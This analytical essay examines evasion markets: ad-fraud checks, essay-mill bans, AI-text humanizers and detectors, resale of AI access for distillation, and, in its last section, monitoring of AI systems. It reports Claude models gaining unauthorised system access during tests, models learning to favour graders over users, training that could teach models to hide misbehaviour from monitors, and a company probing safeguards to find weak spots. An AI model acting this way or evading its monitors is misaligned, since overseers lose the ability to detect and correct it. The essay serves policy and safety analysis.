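By November 2018 more than 500,000 websites had published such files. Google and White Ops compared the files with the requests that 3ve had sent early that year and found that 80.3 percent came from unauthorised sellers. If every platform had enforced these lists of authorised sellers, they would have blocked about four-fifths of 3ve's requests without having to recognise any bots. This estimate is based on traffic from one operation. The lists had evidently not yet deterred 3ve's operators from sending such requests.

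The other fifth came through authorised sellers. Ads.txt confirms who may sell a publisher's space but not whether a person is looking at it. Fraudsters also sell bot visits to real publishers who want a bigger audience and may not know what they are buying. The publisher then offers the space through its usual sellers, so it passes the ads.txt check. Google and White Ops found signs that 3ve also sold traffic this way.

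Strict enforcement of ads.txt would make selling bot visits to real publishers more attractive than impersonating them, but nobody seems to have measured how much fraud has moved from impersonation to selling visits. One branch of 3ve did increasingly switch from fake desktop traffic to fake mobile traffic, including traffic that appeared to come from apps, though it may have had other reasons. To measure the overall effect of ads.txt, researchers would need to compare both kinds of fraud before and after platforms began enforcing it, and they would need a reliable way to recognise the bots that real publishers had bought.

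## What shrinks an evasion market, apart from a better detector?

A student's gain from evasion is the expected loss from a flag times the reduction in the chance of a flag, minus the price of evasion. Governments, companies and universities can change all of these without improving a detector. A ban may raise the price, and keeping detector scores away from resellers may raise the chance of a flag despite evasion. A university can reduce the loss from a flag by refusing to punish students on a score alone, or set work on which evasion products don't reduce the chance of a flag.

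The table applies such changes to two students from the earlier examples. The $15 product would cut the rule-breaker's risk of a flag from 60 to 20 percent, and the honest writer's from 1 to 0.2 percent. Either student would lose $2,000 if flagged.

| Change | Rule-breaker's net gain | Honest writer's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | $785 | $1 |
| Price triples to $45 | $755 | −$29 |
| Evasion removes only half as much risk | $385 | −$7 |
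| Loss from a flag falls to $100 | $25 | −$14 |
| Product has no effect on the check | −$15 | −$15 |

A higher price mainly deters honest writers, who gain little from evasion. Even they may keep buying if they overestimate the risk. The student who put the risk at 10 percent valued evasion at $160, so $45 would still seem cheap.

### Banning the service

Ireland, Australia and England have all banned essay mills. Times Higher Education's *UK ‘falling behind’ in essay mills fight without legislation* reports that Quality and Qualifications Ireland, which enforces the Irish law, called it a success early on and said it had led to the removal of 13 adverts. The Education Hub's *Essay mills are now illegal* (2022) reports that England's ban became law in April 2022 and that a minister wrote to internet platforms asking them to help stop essay mills' advertising.

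England's Quality Assurance Agency never expected the contract cheating law to lead to many convictions. Its spokesman Tom Yates said in Times Higher Education's *Judge contract cheating law culture change not prosecutions* that the law would stop companies advertising and that students could no longer excuse buying essays by saying it was legal. But Times Higher Education's *AI writing services proliferating despite essay mill bans* (2023) reports that in September 2023, legal experts at University College London found that major platforms still carried adverts for contract cheating and that cheap AI writing services had multiplied despite the bans.

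Australia has enforced its 2020 law more actively. Commercial sellers face up to two years in prison and a fine of up to A$111,000, according to Newcastle Weekly's *Court orders block to academic cheating service*. The regulator, the Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency (TEQSA), can ask a court to make internet providers block a site. Hall & Wilcox's *Stop that site!* describes an early case in which TEQSA warned the operators of Assignmenthelp4you.com, who took the site down. The nearly identical Assignmenthelp2u.com soon replaced it. TEQSA then sought orders against 51 internet providers, and the court had both addresses blocked.

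TEQSA later agreed a faster blocking procedure with the large internet providers. The first 40 sites they blocked had been getting about 450,000 visits a month, according to SBS's *Academic cheating crackdown*. TEQSA's *Websites blocked to protect students and academic integrity* reports that the total has since reached 475. TEQSA's database already held more than 2,333 suspected sites at the time of the first blocks, according to Information Age's *Australians blocked from cheating sites*. These figures don't show how many students gave up looking for a seller and how many found another one.

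The first penalty under the Australian law came in March 2026 (TEQSA, *Chegg penalised for contravening academic cheating laws*). Chegg, an American company, sold subscriptions that let students send questions to paid experts. It admitted that these experts had answered three assessment tasks from Monash University in 2021 and 2022, including an exam that a student uploaded and submitted on the same day. Almost four years after the last of these offences, the court ordered Chegg to pay A$500,000, out of a possible A$1.665 million, and A$150,000 in costs. In *Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency v Chegg, Inc*, the judge, Lenehan (2026), expected the penalty to "sting" because Chegg's Australian revenue had dropped to about US$2.2 million a year.

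Chegg's subscriber numbers give a rough idea of what the law achieved. Between 2022 and 2025 they fell by 65 percent worldwide, from 8.1 million to 2.87 million, probably in large part because students could ask a chatbot instead. In Australia they fell by 72 percent, from 117,216 to 33,140, which is about 8,400 fewer subscribers than if they had followed the worldwide trend. The lawsuit TEQSA filed in October 2024 may explain some of that gap, but Australian students may also have taken up chatbots faster, and students who left Chegg for a chatbot haven't necessarily stopped cheating.

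### When the same tool has lawful uses

Chegg told its subscribers not to submit its answers as their own and trained its experts to refuse exam questions. Many of its customers may only have wanted help studying. The court could still act because the regulator had three specific tasks and the Chegg answers that students had copied, in one case with identical errors. Such evidence would be harder to collect against a humanizer, because marketers and honest writers also use it, and there is no published answer to compare with a rewritten essay.

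The wording of the Australian law may also leave out autotypers, even though they have hardly any lawful uses, while covering chatbots, which have many. It defines an academic cheating service as work done for students that is, or could reasonably be regarded as, a substantial part of an assessment task they must do personally. A chatbot that writes an essay seems to fit this definition, and the London researchers warned that laws like this could effectively criminalise ChatGPT. On a plain reading, the definition excludes score reports and autotypers because they contribute nothing to the essay itself. Humanizers are a borderline case.

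Legislators could instead ban selling a tool for a forbidden purpose, and use the adverts as evidence of that purpose. Autotypers advertised as producing "believable typos" would be easy targets. But Roe and colleagues found that humanizer websites rarely mention cheating. Sellers can also quickly rewrite an advert without changing the product.

China's AI labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, forbid people to remove AI labels maliciously or to supply tools for doing so. But Southern Metropolis Daily found such tools on sale at low prices in 2026, so the ban has probably not made selling them very risky.

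American law is narrower. Section 1202 of the US Copyright Act bars people from removing copyright information, such as an author's name, if they know or should know that this will help someone infringe copyright. People who strip AI labels usually want to hide how a picture was made, which doesn't necessarily infringe anyone's copyright. The COPIED Act, a Senate bill from 2024 that its sponsors reintroduced in 2025, would forbid removing information about a file's origin for unfair or deceptive commercial purposes. Someone who removes metadata for privacy wouldn't violate it, but prosecutors would again have to prove the purpose.

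### Controlling scores and claims

Moorhouse and Jia want detection companies to find out who is reselling their scores and close their accounts. This would make evasion less effective. In the earlier example, checking three versions of an essay cut the risk of a flag from 20 percent to 0.8 percent. With $2,000 at stake, that reduces the expected loss from $400 to $16, so closing the accounts would remove a benefit worth up to $384.

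The policy only works for detectors that companies sell exclusively to institutions. The University of Kentucky's teaching centre, CELT, counts dozens of detectors on the market, most of which anyone can use in a web browser. Secrecy also hurts honest students. Washington State University said it cancelled Turnitin's AI detector partly because students couldn't see a problem and raise it with their instructor before the report arrived. A university could end the resale trade by showing every student the official score, but that would help rule-breakers as much as honest students.

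Platforms can make sellers harder to find. TEQSA has worked with Meta, LinkedIn and the classified-ads site Gumtree to remove posts that promote cheating services, according to EducationCareer's *TEQSA set on pro cheaters*. Times Higher Education reported that TEQSA says it has disrupted 925 social media accounts. App stores could also refuse autotypers, though a seller with a website doesn't need an app store. Card companies could hurt sellers more by refusing to process their payments, as they did with sellers of counterfeit software.

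Regulators can also act against false claims about accuracy. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Workado of advertising its AI detector as 98 percent accurate when independent testing had found 53 percent accuracy on general-purpose text. On an even mix of human and AI texts, a coin toss would be right 50 percent of the time. According to the complaint, Workado had trained the tool to classify only academic writing. The commissioners approved a final order 3-0, on 28 August 2025 according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI crackdown continues*. The FTC requires Workado to have reliable evidence for any claim about how well its detectors work, email eligible customers about the settlement, and file four annual compliance reports.

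The case concerned a detector, but it could reduce demand for evasion, because false alarms from bad detectors help sell humanizers. The FTC could apply the same standard to humanizers that promise undetectable text, but the effect would be harder to predict, because driving out worthless products would give buyers more confidence in the ones that remain.

### Making a flag less costly

A growing number of universities have switched off AI detectors. In *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, Davis (2026) explains why Washington State, where he is vice provost, did so. Turnitin checked 148,547 pieces of work there in autumn 2024. Davis calculates that at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, it would have wrongly flagged about 1,485, though this is a slight overestimate because some of the work was presumably AI-written. Between 2023 and 2025, hearing boards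 found the student not responsible in 33 percent of AI cases because the accuser's only evidence was a detector's result.

Washington State already had a rule against using a detector as the only evidence. The rule protected these students from punishment but not from an accusation and a hearing, so it lowered *S* but left it well above zero. The outcomes show only that nobody had proved the case, not that the students were innocent.

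Other universities acted for different reasons. Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026) quotes Vanderbilt University's estimate of how many papers Turnitin might have mislabelled. Canada's Capilano University gave its reasons in *Turnitin access ends April 30th* (2026). Times Higher Education's *Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students’ work to train AI* (2026) covers the first of several British universities to drop Turnitin. ITWeb reports that the universities of Cape Town and the Free State in South Africa have also dropped AI detection.

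| University | Date | Decision | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt | August 2023 | Disabled Turnitin's AI detector | About 750 of 75,000 papers a year might be wrongly labelled |
| Stellenbosch | End of 2025 | Stopped using Turnitin's AI detector | Detection gives only limited control over AI use |
| Washington State | February 2026 | Cancelled Turnitin's AI detector | False flags, students' distress, hidden scores |
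| Capilano | April 2026 | Ended its whole Turnitin licence | Budget, privacy, equity, doubts about effectiveness |
| Southampton | August 2026 | Decided not to renew Turnitin after 2026–27 | Turnitin might train AI on students' work, which the company denies |

Universities don't always leave Turnitin because of AI detection. *More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts* (Luckhurst, 2026) reports that Newcastle and Westminster are also leaving, but Westminster says its version of Turnitin never included the AI detector.

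Nobody seems to have published misconduct rates from before and after such a decision. Turnitin's figures cover only places that kept its detector. The share of English submissions that it rated at least 80 percent AI-written rose from 3.3 percent in mid-2023 to 14.8 percent between October 2025 and February 2026, according to Scoop's *Turnitin Data Shows Transparency About AI Use Benefits Students And Educators*. Detection evidently did not stop the growth, though Turnitin changed the detector between those periods, and AI use might have grown faster without detection.

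A researcher could compare universities that switched off their detectors with similar ones that kept them, by running saved essays from both through the same detector with no consequences for the students. But students who no longer fear being flagged have less reason to use a humanizer, so the detector would flag more of their AI-written essays. AI use could then appear to rise even if it had stayed the same.

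### What happens to honest students?

Kumar (2026), in *AI Is Killing Higher Ed. Here’s How to Save It*, argues that failing to enforce the rules harms honest students, because their grades have to compete with grades for AI-written work and employers may stop trusting any grades. Kumar teaches philosophy, and in an anonymous survey of his introductory class, 68 percent admitted breaking a course's rules on AI. EduStaff's *AI in higher education* (2026) describes the design of a survey of more than 95,000 students at 20 American universities that produced a much lower figure, 9 percent. The survey data date from spring 2024, when chatbots wrote worse essays. One class is a poor sample, but Kumar is right that the older figure is probably too low for 2026.

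He wants universities to switch Pangram on by default in every course. He reports that Dartmouth now lets professors use it and that the University of Chicago treats its results as evidence in hearings. If AI wrote 5 percent of essays and Pangram wrongly flagged one in 10,000 human-written essays, about one flag in 500 would be wrong. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, about one flag in 50 would be wrong.

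These figures hold only if Pangram catches nearly all AI essays, and it may not once students pay for evasion. If every rule-breaker used a humanizer that got 96 percent of AI essays past Pangram, as Undetectable AI did with research abstracts, Pangram would catch 20 of the 500 AI essays among 10,000. At the lower false-positive rate, it would also flag about one honest student, or one in 22 of all flags. At the higher rate, it would flag nine or ten honest students, almost a third of all flags.

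Kumar proposes to reduce the harm from wrongful flags by having flagged students redo the assignment and disciplining only those who are flagged repeatedly. An innocent student would then lose some time, and a cheat would gain nothing. This would shrink the evasion market, as the $100 row in the first table suggests, but it would reduce deterrence in the same proportion. A rule-breaker who faces a 60 percent chance of losing $100 has an expected loss of $60, compared with $1,200 before.

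Mills, in *A brief update*, describes a similar practice in her online writing courses. She had opposed AI detectors for two years, until a student kept handing in work that was clearly not his own. He showed her a document history in which he had typed it out, by hand or with an autotyper, and confessed only after learning that an appeal would put his writing through a detector. She now uses Turnitin but doesn't punish students for a flag. Those who can't discuss their essay have to rewrite it. In autumn 2025 she often apologised to students whom Turnitin had wrongly flagged, yet none of them opposed detection in her anonymous survey. They may have answered differently in a course where a flag could mean expulsion.

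So the objection is strongest where a university removes the detector and keeps grading unsupervised essays as before. *Catching the wrong students* (2026), from the British higher education think tank HEPI, recommends that universities stop using detectors as their main evidence until somebody has independently validated them, and that they redesign assessment at the same time.

### Replacing the detector

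When an exam is supervised, nobody has to guess from the text who wrote it, much as ads.txt meant that nobody had to guess from mouse movements whether an ad space was genuine. A humanizer or autotyper is then no use to the student. Kumar bases most of the grade in his lower-level courses on in-class essay exams. His students write take-home essays only as practice and get credit just for completing them.

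In-person assessments have to be actually supervised. During an in-class assessment, one of Kumar's students at the back of a large lecture hall saw many others using ChatGPT on their phones. According to Wonkhe's *1 in 6 university students has admitted to cheating in online exams*, 42 percent of students in an older survey said they would be less likely to cheat in an exam hall than online.

Exams also test less than essays do, because students have no time to research or rethink an argument and can barely revise on paper. Kumar suggests software that lets them type but blocks the internet, though universities have to license it. Kentucky's teaching centre accepts that direct observation is the only sure way to tell whether students used AI, but warns that it may not suit a course's goals and that paper-only work creates barriers for some students.

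Oral questioning lets students keep writing essays, but questioning the writers of 10,000 essays for 15 minutes each would take 2,500 hours of staff time. A university could instead question a random tenth, which would take 250 hours. If four in five students who had handed in AI work could not explain it, each student who handed in AI work would face an 8 percent risk of exposure. With $2,000 at stake, that is an expected loss of $160, and no humanizer can reduce it. Some students would prepare by studying the AI's essay closely, but they would learn something by doing so.

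Oral questioning can also produce false positives, for example when a student is nervous or speaking a second language, and its error rate is as hard to establish as a detector's. Wonkhe's *AI policies (and related misconduct policies) across the UK* (2026) reviewed the misconduct procedures of all 140 British universities and found that they increasingly rely on declarations, oral questioning and admissions, with fewer safeguards than students' unions might expect. A student pressured to confess is not obviously better off than one whose work received a high AI score.

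Records of the writing process are easier to collect, but autotypers can fake them. The records also expose a student's false starts, working hours and sometimes every keystroke. Mills lets students who object to sharing this history talk to her about the essay instead. Kentucky's teaching centre points out that documenting the process may also take time students could have spent on the work itself.

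Online courses have the fewest alternatives to AI detectors. Their students often can't come to an exam hall, and supervising them by webcam means watching them at home. Mills notes that these courses give many working-class students and parents access to college, so a rule that only supervised work counts could shut out people who have done nothing wrong.

Individual teachers also have little reason to act first. Kumar says that students look for courses whose instructors are easier to fool, so one strict course may lose students to the others. In England, pressure now comes from the regulator. The Office for Students said in November 2026 that assessments must reliably measure what students know, and that universities that fall short could face sanctions, according to EconoTimes' *England Regulator Urges Universities to Make AI-Era Grades Reliable* (2026).

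A supervised exam can attract its own evasion market if enough depends on it. More than two million people take India's medical school entrance exam, competing for roughly 100,000 places. After a suspected leak, the authorities annulled the exam and scheduled a new one. They then ordered the messaging service Telegram blocked nationwide for several days to prevent cheating, The Next Web reported.

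## Who already sells ways around AI companies' access rules?

Most sellers are resellers who run many fraudulent or stolen accounts and use them to pass customers' requests to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Their customers range from academics who cannot open an account where they live to rival AI companies that want to copy a model.

### What the companies look for

AI companies monitor their services for banned uses, banned users and bulk copying. A banned use, such as help with a cyberattack, may be visible in a single request. Bans on users depend instead on who is making the request. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. OpenAI warns that it may suspend people who use or resell its API (which lets other software send requests to a model) from unsupported countries.

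Bulk copying is usually distillation, which is training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. AI companies routinely distil their own models but forbid competitors to do it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst. One such request looks harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that somebody is collecting training data.

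Banning users creates demand for other people's accounts because the company can check an account's location, payment card and activity but cannot see who is typing. Suppose access is worth $100 a month to a programmer in Shanghai. If she signs up openly, the company will almost certainly refuse her because of her location, so rewording her requests would not help. If a reseller's account cuts the chance of refusal to 10 percent, it is worth up to $90 a month to her.

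### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Other buyers want content that the company forbids everywhere. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), a network it calls Storm-2139 altered the capabilities of AI services and resold access to them. The sellers included instructions for making forbidden content, such as non-consensual sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft divides the network into creators, providers and end users, so this trade had already specialised, as the spam trade did.

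In late July 2024, Microsoft noticed that somebody was generating illicit content with its customers' API keys, the codes that identify an account to the service. Its investigators found that the thieves had collected the keys from public websites, as ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services* reports.

Microsoft sued ten foreign defendants in Virginia that December, and the court let it seize a website that the group relied on. In an amended complaint of February 2025, Microsoft (2025) asked for damages and an order to stop the defendants. Seizing a website can interrupt one seller, but it doesn't secure other keys that customers have left exposed. A stolen key can also stay useful for weeks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters who used one for about three weeks to attack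 further organisations.

### Copying Claude through fraudulent accounts

The largest known customers of this trade are AI companies. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of only about 670 per account. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed requests meant to copy Claude with other customers' requests, which made the copying harder to recognise. Whenever Anthropic closed an account, a new one took its place.

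The numbers then grew. In June, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, the company told US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April. Anthropic's September report accuses seven Chinese companies and gives volumes for five of them. The daily averages for Alibaba and Moonshot assume that the count covers all three months:

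| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

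The other two companies used resellers differently. SenseTime bought data vendors' transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own reselling service, and the service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, apparently to collect its customers' exchanges.

These figures cover only the copying that Anthropic detected, so the increase since February could partly reflect better detection. A round of bans may achieve little. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which suggests that the three competitors were renting accounts from the same resellers.

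### How good is the evidence?

None of the three companies accused in February had responded when TechInformed covered the story. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. Researchers replied that there was no evidence for this, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations, according to *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026).

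The American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the accusation on 8 September in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It accuses six companies, including StepFun, which is not among Anthropic's seven. It also describes a cheaper method than fake accounts, in which a company buys premium subscriptions in bulk and shares them among its developers.

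*China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports that China's foreign ministry urged the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears". The commerce ministry called the claims groundless, said that American companies distil models too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. Distillation is common, as Anthropic agrees, but that does not answer the accusation that these companies used false identities and stolen cards to get around a ban.

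Outsiders cannot check how Anthropic linked the accounts to particular companies, because the account records are private. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and uses the cases to argue for export controls on chips. But it describes some specific evidence, such as request data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and says other companies saw the same actors on their own platforms. The evidence that somebody copied Claude on a large scale is therefore stronger than the evidence of how much the copying contributed to any one Chinese model.

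### Do buyers get the model they pay for?

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) investigated "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known models without disclosing how they obtain it. The study found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 academic papers, many by authors in places such as China where the official services are unavailable. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17.

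The researchers tested 24 models sold by three popular services. They compared each model's answers to chosen questions with "fingerprints", the typical response patterns of known models. Eleven of the 24 failed the test, and three more differed substantially from the official model. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84 percent through Google's service but about 37 percent through the resellers. A failed fingerprint test does not prove that a seller swapped the model, and the results may not apply to the other 14 services. Still, a researcher who published results from one of these services could easily have described the wrong model.

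A seller who substitutes a cheaper model can undercut the official price and still make a profit. Using stolen keys also lowers costs, and selling customers' conversations can help offset them. According to Anthropic, resellers often save conversations without permission and sell them to AI companies as training data. Customers who use a reseller because of a regional ban may therefore lose privacy as well as money.

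Some AI companies also substitute a competitor's model for their own. Anthropic found that Moonshot had forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. DeepSeek did something similar, and one of its customers unknowingly sent working login details for a Russian government database to an American company.

Sellers on criminal forums have advertised chatbots without restrictions, such as WormGPT, since 2023. They may run an openly available model, resell an ordinary one through stolen accounts, as Storm-2139 did, or take the money and deliver nothing. Buyers can see whether the chatbot answers a forbidden question but may be unable to judge whether the answer is correct, which makes the chatbot a credence good. Buyers who are cheated can hardly complain to the police. The shadow API results make relabelling plausible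 here too, but they don't show how common it is, because those services sold ordinary models to a mostly different group of buyers.

### How far is this the same trade?

Much of the demand comes from people whom AI companies correctly identify as barred, such as the programmer in Shanghai. An honest student, by contrast, buys a humanizer because a detector might mistake her work for AI writing. A more accurate check would make a reseller's help more valuable to the programmer if it caught only people who signed up openly. Only lifting the ban or offering her a good enough alternative would remove her reason to buy.

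The sellers and the more determined buyers behave much as they do in other evasion markets. In a form of score access, one AI company sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests to find out which ones its safeguards would miss, then used the successful methods in a larger campaign. Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's cybersecurity abilities and moved to an older Claude model and a competitor's model, because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards.

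Resellers also make it harder to judge a customer by past behaviour. Anthropic describes one account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer used it to write a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The research could have served medicine or weapons development, so the company's automated checks did not block the request. Anthropic could not use the account's other messages to tell which purpose the customer had, because other people had written them.

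AI chip smugglers evade checks on who is buying the chips and where they are going. In December 2025 the US Department of Justice announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips using false shipping papers. The Chip Security Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would require advanced chips to include a way to verify their location. This could reveal a chip that had been moved to China, but not a Chinese company using one abroad. The White House alleges that Moonshot obtained access to Nvidia GB300 servers from Thailand (Park, 2026, *White House Alleges Moonshot AI Conducted ‘Covert Industrial Distillation’ of Anthropic’s Fable*). If the servers stayed in Thailand, a location check would have found nothing wrong, and detecting Moonshot's access would have required checking who was using them.

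Open-weight models, which people can download and run without an account or a provider's monitoring, give buyers an alternative to all these sellers. Moonshot's K3 is one such model, and SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) reported that it was the largest yet. Running a very large model takes expensive hardware, and people who need the best closed models may still turn to resellers. But a somewhat weaker model is probably good enough for many banned uses, which limits what resellers can charge.

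The two markets are also connected. Anthropic says its safeguards do not carry over when another company distils Claude. If a company evades the access rules to distil Claude and then publishes its model, everyone else can use that model without being monitored.

### What do identity checks add?

When Anthropic sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, it can require customers to prove who they are, and it bans those who don't. This makes it harder for a banned customer to return under a new email address and raises the price of a fraudulent account.

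At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. At that rate, if a reseller has to pay $50 for an identity that passes the check and Anthropic closes the account after a day, the identity adds about 6 cents to the cost of each exchange. If the account survives for 30 days, it adds only 0.2 cents. Identity checks therefore depend on quick bans to raise resellers' costs, just as CAPTCHAs did. They also do little against stolen keys, because the accounts belong to real customers who could pass the check.

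Identity checks also burden honest customers. Suppose that 5,000 of a million accounts belong to resellers, and that the company demands identification from 90 percent of the resellers and 1 percent of the other customers. It would then ask 4,500 resellers and 9,950 honest customers. If one in 20 of the honest customers asked could not or would not comply, about 500 would lose their accounts. Some might lack an accepted document, and others might not want an AI company to connect their conversations to their legal name. Anthropic's report doesn't give real figures for these quantities.

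The American agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected copiers receive. This could spoil a competitor's training data without revealing which accounts the company has flagged. But a wrongly suspected customer would also get worse answers, and would not know there was a decision to appeal.

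## Does the pattern hold when the thing monitored is an AI system?

AI companies monitor their own models as well as their customers. They want to know whether a model has deceived somebody, reached a system it should not have reached or worked against its instructions. A model has no money and cannot shop for a humanizer, so the history of essay detectors and spam filters may not apply. The argument that it does has four premises:

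1. Monitors make errors.
2. Flags are costly to somebody.
3. Somebody therefore gains from fewer flags.
4. Repeated adjustment against a monitor produces behaviour that the monitor misses.

If all four are true, a monitor becomes less reliable as more depends on its results. They are true of student essays, where the student gains from fewer flags and the humanizer's developer makes the adjustments. With AI systems, the adjustments can happen without anyone intending them, and the people who gain may have no part in them.

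### Errors and false alarms

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives a detailed example of what a search can miss. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems while taking cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

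Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, records of what a model wrote and did, and found three incidents. It had overlooked another group of transcripts in which the model had internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August 2026 while preparing material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and found a fourth incident there. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, first scanning them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and then having Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

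If this search caught only half of such incidents, it would have had a 6 percent chance (0.5⁴) of finding all four known ones. Its catch rate is therefore probably higher, if the four are typical. They may not be, because all four happened in tests built by one outside partner, and Anthropic already knew about them when it designed the search.

The 9.2 million transcripts also show that a false alarm can take little human time and do little harm, since no innocent student had to attend a hearing. Claude read the transcripts, which would have taken a person about 153,000 hours at one minute each, or 77 years of full-time work.

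False alarms do more harm when a monitor interrupts work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) distinguishes monitoring after the event from measures that block an action. Suppose an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, takes 500 actions per task. A monitor that blocks one harmless action in 1,000 would interrupt 39 percent of tasks (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). If it blocked one in 10,000, it would interrupt 5 percent.

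### Who gains from fewer flags?

A firm whose agents keep stopping has a reason to want a monitor that raises fewer alarms. If the firm in this example runs 10,000 tasks a month and each interruption costs $5 in employee time, the lower false-alarm rate saves it about $17,000 a month. The new monitor might be more accurate, or it might have a higher threshold and miss more harmful actions. The firm might never learn about those misses, though it would notice the savings immediately.

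Such a firm would not need an evasion service, because it could choose an AI company with a more lenient monitor or tell employees to approve whatever the agent asks to do. Individual customers who dislike interruptions could also switch companies or approve every request. This is conjecture, since no study seems to have measured how much such preferences affect which AI products people buy or how companies set their thresholds.

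There is more evidence about developers, although it does not establish their motives. A company that wants to release a model benefits if its own test results stay below the level that would require extra precautions. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version, Anthropic put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

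METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company might describe 1.97 as less than two because it wanted to avoid a flag or because it sincerely believed its estimate was too high, as Anthropic did.

Monitoring can also have gaps without anyone paying to evade it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months while its bioweapon filters were off. This is evidence that a company can fail to apply its own safeguards, but not that the contractors wanted fewer interruptions or that anyone switched the filters off to please them.

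Companies sometimes accept delays, too. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some training to improve safety after a series of incidents. But the decision was theirs, and a competitor could decide differently.

### Training instead of trade

Training makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that scores well. If the score includes a monitor's verdict, training can teach the model to hide misbehaviour rather than stop misbehaving. In an evasion market, a seller has to find out what works and persuade people to pay for it. Training can produce evasion without a seller and without anyone wanting to deceive the monitor. The developer may only have wanted fewer bad results.

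This is one reason to be careful with a model's written reasoning. Many models work through a problem in ordinary language before they answer, and a monitor can read this "chain of thought" for signs of a harmful plan. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that developers should try to preserve this way of monitoring models. On hard tasks, current models use the text as working memory, so a plan that takes a lot of thought is likely to leave traces in it.

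Korbak and colleagues call the opportunity fragile. A model may not need to write out its reasoning for easier tasks, and the text does not always reflect how it reached its answer. Training that rewards reasoning for looking good could make the text a less accurate record, and new types of model might reason without words. They recommend that developers measure how well monitors can read a model's reasoning, publish the results and consider them when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it. They see this as an addition to other safeguards.

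A developer who follows this advice gives up a convenient way to correct bad reasoning. As in Frankel and Kartik's model, the commitment is hard to keep, because a developer would most like to use reasoning that nobody has trained to look good.

Developers already put pressure on this safeguard. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, his commentary on the August report, Mowshowitz says Anthropic exposed its models' reasoning to grading pressure quite a lot. Apollo Research tests whether AI models scheme against their developers. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint work with OpenAI in which models increasingly favoured their grader's preferences over users' instructions as training went on.

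These findings partly support the fourth premise. They show that training can lead a model to focus on its grader, but not that any model in use has learned to hide a dangerous plan from its monitor. As a result, Cotra writes, when a model does well on an alignment test, outsiders find it hard to tell whether training made it safer or taught it to game the test.

### What a developer can control

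A university can't decide how its students learn to write, and anyone can buy the detectors used on them. An AI developer chooses what goes into a model's training, which systems the model can reach and what it learns about the monitor, and the model can't buy a score report as a student can. The developer can also keep one monitor's results out of training and compare them with those of the monitors it used in training. If the results begin to diverge, something may have gone wrong.

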